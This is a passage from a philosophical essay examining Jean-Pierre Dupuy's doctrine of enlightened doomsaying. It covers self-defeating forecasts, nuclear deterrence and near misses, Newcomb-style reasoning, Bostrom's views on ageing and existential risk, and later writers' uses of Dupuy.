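But 526 people die after the true forecast, and only 100 die after the false forecast of 1,000. A prophet who cares more about lives than about accuracy will therefore exaggerate, as Jonas allows. The exaggeration may not work for long, because people who notice it will discount the next warning.

In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, showed that public predictions can in principle come true even though people react to them. Their argument assumes that the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. If one plots the death toll against the forecast in the flood example, the line must cross the diagonal on which the two are equal. The proof shows that such a forecast exists, but a forecaster still has to know how people will react to find it.

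Dupuy's catastrophe does not meet the condition, because it either happens or does not. If a prophet announces it, people take action and it does not happen. If he announces that all will be well, they do nothing and it happens. People's response makes either forecast false, and there is no intermediate value to forecast instead. This is the paradox of enlightened doomsaying. Dupuy rewrites Guesnerie's formula for a future nobody wants, as an image repulsive and credible enough to trigger the actions that would prevent it. The rewritten formula fails for the same reason, because if those actions succeed, the future that was supposed to guide them does not exist.

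Financial markets come close to providing a real case of a forecast that defeats itself. If investors believed a forecast that share prices would collapse in June, they would sell at once, and prices would collapse before June. Dupuy uses the example to show that some forecasts fail for logical reasons rather than because the forecaster knows too little.

Dupuy is less consistent about how people react to a catastrophe they consider certain. In the Stanford paper of 2005, he writes that the catastrophe cannot be the fixed point, because the prospect of it would lead people to stop it. In the 2020 article, he quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who thought that people who are certain of imminent war help to bring it about, and that people who are certain of peace act carelessly and also lead us to war. If Jaspers is right, a forecast of war comes true and is therefore a valid fixed point.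 The paradox arises only if certainty of disaster spurs people to act, but Dupuy's later criticism of writers who predict the collapse of civilisation holds only if that certainty paralyses them.

### Keeping the disaster in the future as an accident

Dupuy's solution is to add "barring an accident" to the formula. The catastrophe remains part of the fixed future, but only as an accident with a tiny weight, which he writes as ε. The prospect of it frightens people into acting, and deterrence works with weight 1 − ε. If ε were zero, people would have nothing to fear and would stop taking the precautions that keep them safe, so they can get close to perfect safety but never reach it.

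The idea comes from nuclear strategy. Dupuy (2021), in *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, points out that criminal law deters people partly because they see what happens to those who break it. Nuclear deterrence cannot rely on such examples, since even one failure would be too many. The threat to retaliate is not credible either, because a government that carried it out would be committing suicide. Some strategists concluded that the weapons deter simply by existing. Bernard Brodie, the best known of them, wrote in 1973 that deterrence works well partly because people fear that it may fail in some great crisis, and that in these circumstances "one does not tempt fate". Dupuy uses ε to supply the missing example of failure, which he places in the future.

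Brodie's remark makes sense in occurring time, where fear of a possible failure is enough. Dupuy insists that his own claim is different, because projected time has no branches for history to take and the accident is already inscribed in the future, "rather like a slip of the pen". He compares the result to a quantum superposition, a state that combines two outcomes which exclude each other in ordinary experience.

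It is hard to say what ε measures. In the Stanford paper, Dupuy calls it a probability. In the same year, Dupuy and Grinbaum deny that the weight is an objective probability or has anything to do with how often the catastrophe occurs. The 2020 article justifies this denial on the grounds that probabilities apply to alternatives joined by "or", while a necessary future contains only things joined by "and". The comparison with physics does not help, because physicists use the weights in a quantum superposition to predict how often each result will turn up when they repeat a measurement. If ε cannot be used this way, it is unclear why Dupuy wants it to be as small as possible, since a small weight is reassuring only if it makes the catastrophe less likely.

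### Near misses

The 2020 article replaces the formula with a description. The prophet should announce a future that superposes the catastrophe and its absence, so that the announcement deters people but leaves them hope. Dupuy finds a model in Philip K. Dick's story *The Minority Report*, in which three seers predict crimes so that the police can arrest people who have not yet committed them. When one seer disagrees with the other two, the dissent is part of the report it contradicts. In the same way, the prophecy should announce that disaster will be avoided, with the disaster still visible in it like a watermark.

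Dupuy's main historical example is nuclear near misses. *MAD Made World*, which the editors of the journal *Inference* adapted from Dupuy's French, reports that Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, believed the world had come within inches of destruction twenty or thirty times. McNamara concluded that luck, not deterrence, had saved it. Dupuy suggests that the near misses may have protected people by keeping them from getting used to the danger. He concludes from the Cold War that we should stay neither too close to the abyss nor too far from it.

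He explains the feeling with the example of his daughter, who flew from Rio de Janeiro to Paris the day before an Air France plane on the same route crashed into the Atlantic. He dates the crash to 2011, but it happened on 1 June 2009. Planes land safely every day without frightening anyone, and he wonders whether he would have felt the same fear if she had flown a month earlier. A near miss is different because the image of the disaster stays attached to the fact that it didn't happen.

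The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 supports his suggestion, because within a year the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct line and agreed to limit nuclear tests. But a near miss can alarm only people who know about it, and the public did not learn until after the Cold War that in 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had judged a report of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. Relying on near misses to stay alert is also dangerous. If each of 25 incidents had a one-in-ten chance of ending in war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would be about 7 per cent.

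The same arithmetic applies to ε if one reads it as a yearly chance of catastrophe, which Dupuy says one should not do. If the yearly chance is 0.001, the chance of escaping for 1,000 years is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe is about 63 per cent. Over 5,000 years it rises to more than 99 per cent. Dupuy reaches a similar conclusion in a passage that Shores quotes from *Economy and the Future*, where he writes that if people do not tempt fate, it may forget about them for a very long time, "but not forever".

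Dupuy, in *The War That Must Not Occur*, is more hopeful and thinks it may be in our power to postpone catastrophe for ever. A constant yearly risk, however small, rules this out, so the risk would have to keep shrinking quickly. If it were 10 per cent in the coming century and halved in every century after that, humanity would have about an 81 per cent chance of never meeting the catastrophe. Yet on Dupuy's account, a shrinking danger makes people careless. He also writes that luck will one day grow tired of the coin always coming up heads. A run of heads does not make tails more likely on the next toss, but he is right that tails will almost certainly come if the tossing never stops.

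### Can a fixed future depend on what people do?

Shores sets out Dupuy's model with some sympathy, then lists questions it leaves open. One is how the future can depend on the present causally but not counterfactually. Dupuy holds that our actions cause the future, but that the future would be the same whatever we did.

This combination is consistent. If a gunman kills a man whom a second gunman was about to shoot, the first gunman caused the death, although the man would have died anyway. But the combination gives people no reason to act. Precautions are useless if humanity would perish whatever we did, and we could skip them if it would survive whatever we did, even if they are what will in fact save us.

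In Dupuy's view of time, the past, instead of the future, depends counterfactually on what we do now. Newcomb's problem shows how this could work. A predictor sets out a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box. He has already put a million dollars in the closed box if and only if he foresaw that the player would take it alone. A player who takes only the closed box reasons that if she had taken both, he would have foreseen it and left the closed one empty. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2014), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, turn this reasoning into a theory of games whose solution is the outcome that its own prediction brings about. They prove that exactly one such outcome exists in finite games where players move in turn, know all earlier moves and are never indifferent between outcomes. There may be none when players choose without seeing each other's moves, according to *Perfect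 Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019).

The mathematics is sound, but it does not support the idea that the future stays the same whatever people do. A player who takes both boxes gets $1,000 instead of $1 million, so the result depends on her choice.

Shores also reconstructs how a prophecy can be true in projected time even if the disaster never comes. Dupuy lets the truth of some statements depend on when people make them. "By 2100 the catastrophe will necessarily have happened" can be true today and become false in 2100 if nothing has happened by then. On this account, Jonah told the truth, but so did everyone who has wrongly predicted a date for the end of the world. If a forecast can be true today whatever happens later, its truth gives nobody a reason to prepare.

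Shores also asks why people should not fix a good future instead, since they could then do only what brings it about. Dupuy's answer has to be Jaspers's point that people who are sure of peace grow careless and stop working for it. That rules out a bare promise that all will be well, but not a forecast that people will escape *because* they will build the defences, which has the same form as Massé's plan. Whether such a forecast works depends on whether each person builds or leaves it to the others. Dupuy's 2020 restatement, in which the disaster is only a watermark in good news, is much closer to Shores's suggestion.

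### The same argument in ordinary time

Much of the argument about ε holds without the loop. Suppose that when people believe the chance of a catastrophe is p, their precautions bring the real chance to 1/(1 + 1,000,000p). If they believe it is zero, they do nothing and the catastrophe is certain. If they believe it is 0.001, the real chance is also about 0.001, so this belief is a fixed point. Belief in perfect safety defeats itself, as Dupuy says, even though the future is still an ordinary tree. The all-or-nothing paradox also disappears, because the forecaster announces a chance instead of a yes or no, and people's reaction to it is smooth, as the 1954 proofs require.

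Dupuy says that in occurring time his formula would be a tautology, since a deterrent that fails with probability ε works with probability 1 − ε. But "complacency raises risk" is a claim about behaviour that could be false. Airline pilots go through their checklists although crashes are very rare, which suggests that good habits can partly replace fear.

Dupuy and Grinbaum's example of projected time also fits the ordinary view. In March 2004 Sir John Stevens, the head of London's police, said there was an "inevitability" that some terrorist attack would get through, but that his job was to make sure it did not. In July 2005 bombers killed 52 people in the city. A police force that faces many plots can expect to miss one eventually and still try to stop each of them, so Stevens had not contradicted himself.

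Human extinction can happen only once, so nobody can learn from an earlier failure, and people easily treat a chance of one in a thousand as zero. Someone who pictures the catastrophe as already part of the future cannot dismiss it so easily, which may be the real advantage of projected time. Dupuy would not mind this defence, since, as Shores reports, he asks only that a view of time be consistent and useful, not that it be true. He compares the choice to a physicist's choice of geometry. A physicist can check whether a geometry makes calculations easier, but Dupuy offers no evidence that people who adopt projected time take more precautions than people who simply know the odds.

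## Dangerous technology, human extinction and later uses of Dupuy

Dupuy denies that anyone can know the odds of the dangers that worry him most. His reasons draw on Hannah Arendt's view of technology. In *The Human Condition* (1958) she distinguished making from acting. A carpenter who makes a table works from a plan, stops when the table is finished, and can break it up if it turns out badly. Someone who acts among other people, by founding a party or starting a quarrel, sets off a chain of reactions that nobody can undo or predict the end of. Arendt thought that scientists had begun to act on nature in the same way, for instance by splitting atoms.

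In *Existe-t-il encore des catastrophes naturelles*, Dupuy argues that people have always had to live with actions that turn against them like alien powers, and that religion, tragedy and politics probably grew out of the need to contain them. None of these can contain a process already under way in the atmosphere. Such processes produce droughts and cyclones that nobody will have made, because making something involves a goal and these processes have none. He therefore thinks that people who trust engineers to repair the damage done by engineering misunderstand technology. They treat it as making things, when it has become a way of starting processes that nobody can stop.

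The history of the ozone layer supports half of this. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as safe refrigerants, and nobody meant them to thin the layer. But governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, industry found substitutes, and the layer is slowly recovering. So people can stop a process they unintentionally started in nature, if politicians and engineers work together. Carbon dioxide is a harder case, because whole economies depend on the fuels that produce it.

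Dupuy sees pride as the main danger. He recalls that Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, said physicists had "known sin", and later explained that he meant the sin of pride. They had given humanity a power that let it claim to decide between good and evil. But Dupuy does not accuse engineers of playing God. He points out that the Bible presents human beings as partners in creation, and that Christianity helped to strip nature of its taboos. He worries that nothing has replaced those taboos as a source of limits.

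### Even odds for humanity

Dupuy begins his Stanford paper with a forecast by Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, who in 2003 put the chance of surviving to 2100 at no better than fifty-fifty. Rees thought that accidents and attacks involving new technology could be graver than the nuclear threat. Dupuy also cites Bill Joy, an American computer scientist, who warned in *Wired* in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Their warnings are useful to Dupuy's argument because neither man was hostile to technology.

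Dupuy takes Rees to mean the survival of humankind, but Rees wrote of "our present civilisation on Earth", which could collapse without everyone dying. Dupuy also goes on to reject estimates of this kind because they are not based on a record of past cases. He uses Rees's estimate to alarm his audience and does no calculation with it.

### Bostrom's daily tsunami

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a very different lesson from the 2004 tsunami. Dupuy does not name the text he has in mind, which is probably Bostrom's *A Proactive Response to the Tsunami Disaster*, dated 19 January 2005, less than four weeks after the wave. In Dupuy's account, Bostrom starts from the fact that about 100,000 people die of age-related causes every day. If a tsunami about half as deadly as that of 2004 travelled round the world and killed them, people would be horrified and would demand action at once.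 Yet they resign themselves to dying of old age, which Bostrom thinks is inconsistent.

Dupuy replies that Bostrom has turned mortality into a problem to be solved. He quotes the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who describes illness and death at any age in the same way. Dupuy considers this the last step in the anthropodicy that began with Rousseau, and thinks it takes away the meaning that people had given death.

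Bostrom's own writings contain an answer to this. In *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, Bostrom (2005) represents ageing as a dragon that tyrannises the planet. In a summary of the fable, he grants that resignation made sense while nobody could do anything about ageing, but says that scientists can now identify research that might lead to ways of slowing it. In *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life-Extension*, a book review and not a reply to Dupuy, Bostrom (2005) compares the acceptance of ageing to the attachment that some hostages form to their captors. The attachment helps them cope, but it does harm if they then obstruct the rescue. When longer lives might cause a problem, he wants people to ask whether avoiding it is "worth sacrificing up to 100,000 lives per day".

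Bostrom's numbers do not show that people are inconsistent, because a wave kills children and young parents along with the old and destroys whole villages at once. Someone who dies at ninety also loses fewer years than a child does, at least while nobody can slow ageing. If a treatment could give a ninety-year-old another fifty healthy years, the two losses would be much closer. The comparison therefore depends on how near such a treatment is.

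Dupuy's objection also has a gap, because Bostrom's review argues for longer healthy lives, and a life of 150 years still has a beginning and an end. Only living for ever, as Kurzweil hopes to do, would remove the end. Dupuy says openly that he is sliding down a slope to show what lies at the bottom, but he gives no reason why medicine must end up there. He makes a similar comparison himself when he calls preventable diseases "silent tsunamis". He would presumably say that those deaths differ from deaths by ageing because doctors can prevent them. Bostrom rejects that difference because he finds no meaningful line between disease and normal ageing at the level of genes and chemistry.

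Dupuy (2022), in *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement*, returns to Bostrom to discuss existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Dupuy takes the loss of prospects to mean that humanity never gets beyond its present condition to a "post-human" one. This reading is too narrow, since Bostrom's definition also covers other permanent losses, such as an unending world tyranny. Dupuy objects that pursuing the post-human future through synthetic biology, nanobiotechnology and artificial intelligence raises the risk of extinction. He compares the situation to a cyclone, which is calm at the centre and most violent just outside it. He names artificial intelligence but does not discuss how it might cause extinction.

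Dupuy has found a real tension here, because someone who counts staying human as a catastrophe has a reason to accept great dangers. But a person can want to move beyond being human without rushing. Bostrom had argued in 2002 for delaying the most dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them.

### Why Dupuy rejects the numbers

In 1921 Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes distinguished risk, where past frequencies give the odds, from uncertainty, where they do not. Leonard Savage's work in the 1950s led economists to drop the distinction. In his theory, a probability measures how strongly a person believes something, as revealed by her choices, so she can assign one even to an event that has never happened. Dupuy thinks this treats all uncertainty as a lack of knowledge. He holds that the uncertainty about new dangers is objective, and that further research may not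 remove it.

Dupuy's first example is ecosystems, which absorb a great deal of damage and then collapse suddenly at a threshold, with a warning only when it is too late. Far from the threshold, cost-benefit analysis is useless because the damage seems to have no consequences. Close to it, he says, the analysis is meaningless because people must not cross the threshold, whatever the benefit.

Suppose a lake can take between 100 and 200 tonnes of fertiliser a year before it dies, and every amount in this range is equally likely to be the limit. Each tonne above 100 adds one percentage point to the chance of killing the lake. If the lake is worth 1,000 and a tonne of fertiliser brings in 3, each extra tonne costs 10 on average, so the farmers should stop at 100. The calculation is useful even though nobody knows the exact limit. But Dupuy can ask where the range came from. If it should start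 at 50 instead, farmers who stop at 100 run a one-in-three risk of killing the lake.

Technical systems are also unpredictable because small early events can grow until they fix a system's later direction. Water-cooled reactors, for example, became the standard in nuclear power partly because the US Navy had chosen them for submarines. Dupuy adds that no one can predict a future that depends on future knowledge, because foreseeing a discovery would mean already having made it. Both points show that detailed forecasts will fail, but people may still be able to judge one outcome more likely than another, which is all that Savage's theory requires.

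Many researchers on existential risk do reason in Savage's way, multiplying the size of a loss by its probability. Bostrom has used an estimate of 10 million billion future lives. On that estimate, lowering the chance of extinction by one in 100 million would save 100 million lives on average. Dupuy's suspicion is most persuasive here, because nobody has evidence to distinguish a reduction of one in 100 million from one in a trillion, which would save only 10,000 lives on average.

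Governments still have to choose which dangers to guard against, with or without numbers. Project Syndicate's *Coping with Catastrophic Risks* calculates the expected losses from a tsunami like the one in 2004. A tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century kills 2,500 a year on average, and better warnings would have cost far less than the expected losses. The article explains that politicians did nothing because a disaster of this kind will probably not happen while they are in office. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, the philosopher Peter Singer argued on Project Syndicate that people should be guided by the best estimates of whether prevention will save lives, and at what cost. A new technology, unlike tsunamis, has no historical record on which to base such estimates, but a ministry that can pay for either a sea wall or safer laboratories still has to judge which danger is greater.

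### Moral luck

Dupuy also thinks that probability leaves out part of the ethics. If two thirds of the balls in an urn are black, it is right to bet on black, even if a white ball comes out. But moral judgement also depends on the outcome, which philosophers call moral luck. A man who has drunk too much drives home in the rain, brakes too late at a red light and slides over the crossing. If he kills a child, the law, other people and he himself will judge him more harshly than if nobody had been there, although he did the same thing.

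Dupuy takes another example from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. A painter called Gauguin leaves his wife and children for Tahiti, hoping to paint masterpieces. Williams argued that only success could justify Gauguin's choice, and that Gauguin could not know in advance whether he would succeed. Dupuy sees humanity in the same position, because it has staked its future on its technology and only the outcome will show whether it was right.

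But the drunk driver is at fault even if the crossing is empty, because he made a death more likely, and that judgement depends on the odds. Looking back also works badly for extinction, because nobody would be left to do it. Dupuy concludes that people should act now so that their descendants never have to say "too late". This is good advice, but it does not help people decide which dangers to deal with first.

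### Optimism before a crash

Dupuy does use probabilities when he writes about extreme events. In *Penser les évènements extrêmes*, Dupuy (2010) defines the weight of a chance event as its size multiplied by its probability, which is the calculation that researchers on existential risk make. He then borrows a story from the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, in which a sailor sets out in thick fog without knowing whether he is on a pond, a lake or an ocean. The longer he sails without seeing the far shore, the larger the water probably is and the further he can expect to have left. If the expected time left is always half the time already spent, he can expect 5 more days after 10 days and 50 more after 100. He is most confident just before the shore appears. Dupuy thinks speculators in a bubble are in the same position.

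He concludes that the more reason people have for optimism, the more they should be on their guard, because the end is probably near. That reason is wrong, because on the same assumptions the chance of reaching the shore within the next day falls from about 25 per cent after 10 days to about 3 per cent after 100. But caution still makes sense if the damage grows while people wait, as it does in a bubble. If a crash costs 10 after 10 days and 100 after 100 days, the expected loss over the next day rises from about 2.5 to about 3, so a long run of good days is no reason to relax.

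In the 2022 article, Dupuy calls the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, an "enlightened doomsayer". Thiel's foundation finances Imitatio, where Dupuy has directed research. Thiel argued in 2008 that investors leave the collapse of capitalism out of their calculations because it is too horrible to consider. Dupuy illustrates this with a share that will be worth $100 if capitalism survives. If an investor thinks the chance of survival is 10 per cent, the share's expected value is $10. But according to Thiel, investors in recent bubbles paid close to $100, because the share is worth $100 in every future in which they are still in business.

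This reasoning is better than Dupuy suggests when he compares it to an advertisement boasting that all lottery winners had bought a ticket. Cash would also be worthless after the collapse, so only the futures in which capitalism survives can affect an investor's choice between the share and cash. This is alarming for everyone else, because it means share prices can stay high however likely the catastrophe is.

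### What later writers took from him

The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek adapted the doctrine for radical politics. In *First as Tragedy, Then as Farce* (2009), he recommends accepting the catastrophe as fate, looking back from it to see what people could have done, and doing those things now. He returned to the doctrine in 2012, and Shores notes in *Diabolical Diagramming* that Žižek examines it in a religious context.

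The French collapse theorists, who predict the end of industrial civilisation, also drew on Dupuy's ideas. One of them, the former environment minister Yves Cochet, wrote in 2019 that the collapse of globalised society was certain by about 2030 and that people could now change its course only slightly. In 2020 Dupuy called their cause just but rejected their version of his ideas. He complained that they credited him with a claim he calls absurd, that people have the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe if they hold it to be certain. He thinks they confuse the certain with the inevitable.

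Certainty is about what people know and inevitability is about what can happen, so an event can be certain without having been inevitable. Someone who has watched a glass break is certain that it broke, though it might easily have stayed on the shelf. Dupuy's catastrophe is the reverse, inevitable but not certain. In the Stanford paper, Dupuy calls it "at once necessary and improbable", because it belongs to the fixed future only as an accident. Cochet's collapse is certain and almost beyond anyone's influence, so it leaves people very little to do. But the misreading is easy to understand. Shores quotes Dupuy as writing that a threat becomes far more credible "if it appears to be something that is inevitable", and few people who hear that a disaster is inevitable will go on thinking it improbable.

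Ware (2022), in *Beginning Again at the End*, calls Dupuy one of Anders's most sophisticated readers but considers his doctrine a dead end. Ware doubts that believing in a fated catastrophe would move anyone to act, especially if they can only keep postponing it. He describes its politics as "liberal and survivalist", since it aims to preserve what exists and offers no picture of a better society. But people who want a different society also need to survive long enough to build it. Ware also compares Dupuy to a patient who dreads a breakdown that has already happened, because the disasters of climate change have already begun. That is a fair point about the climate, but extinction cannot already have happened.

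Brewer (2026), in *Apocalypse-Blindness and Insight*, reports that philosophers concerned with extinction, existential risk and climate change are rediscovering Anders. Anders thought the atomic bomb was so new that it ended historical novelty. Brewer sees a contradiction in this, because Anders discovers that an event can change the basic conditions of human life and then disavows the discovery. The criticism bears on Dupuy's argument, which extends Anders's ideas to later technologies and so has to assume that these technologies can change those conditions again. The revival of Anders is not evidence that Dupuy influenced research on existential risk. Bostrom's first paper on the subject and *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* both appeared in 2002, so the two lines of thought could easily have begun independently.

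### Who has to share the feared future

Dupuy's loop works only if many people act on the same picture of the future. Shores asks how this could happen when companies and politicians with a stake in fossil fuels would have to understand projected time, adopt it, and then coordinate with everyone else against their own interests. The doctrine is meant to make people act, but it may lead those who see how unlikely such coordination is to give up.

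Shores retells a story by the American writer Douglas Rushkoff, who was asked to speak to five wealthy men about the future of technology. One of them was building an underground bunker, and the group spent the next hour discussing how to control their guards once money had lost its value. These men took the catastrophe seriously enough to spend money on it, but they were preparing to escape it rather than prevent it. This is a serious difficulty for Dupuy under any of the rival explanations of why people fail to believe, because even people who believe completely may respond this way.

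Shores prefers a model based on the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, in which several futures are still competing. The painter Francis Bacon threw paint at unfinished pictures and let the accident reshape the rest. Activists would similarly disrupt the fossil-fuel industry at chosen points and hope that the effects spread. Shores argues that this is not reckless, because when catastrophe is very likely, making the outcome less certain can only reduce the danger. But a disruption can make things worse, for instance if drivers stuck behind a blocked road turn against the activists.

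Shores reports that the French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas raised a related worry in 2008. Pelopidas observed that the doctrine is so hard to put into practice that people might do nothing, trust to luck and expect solutions to arrive in time. Dupuy wrote in 2020 that a group or its representatives could take over the prophet's role by agreeing on a future that they will all treat as fixed. His model is still French planning. The firms that took part in Massé's plan expected to gain from the growth it announced, but some of those who would have to agree on a feared future gain from the activities that bring it closer. Dupuy does not say how to persuade them, and he concedes in a passage Shores quotes that enlightened doomsaying "is not a blueprint for political action".
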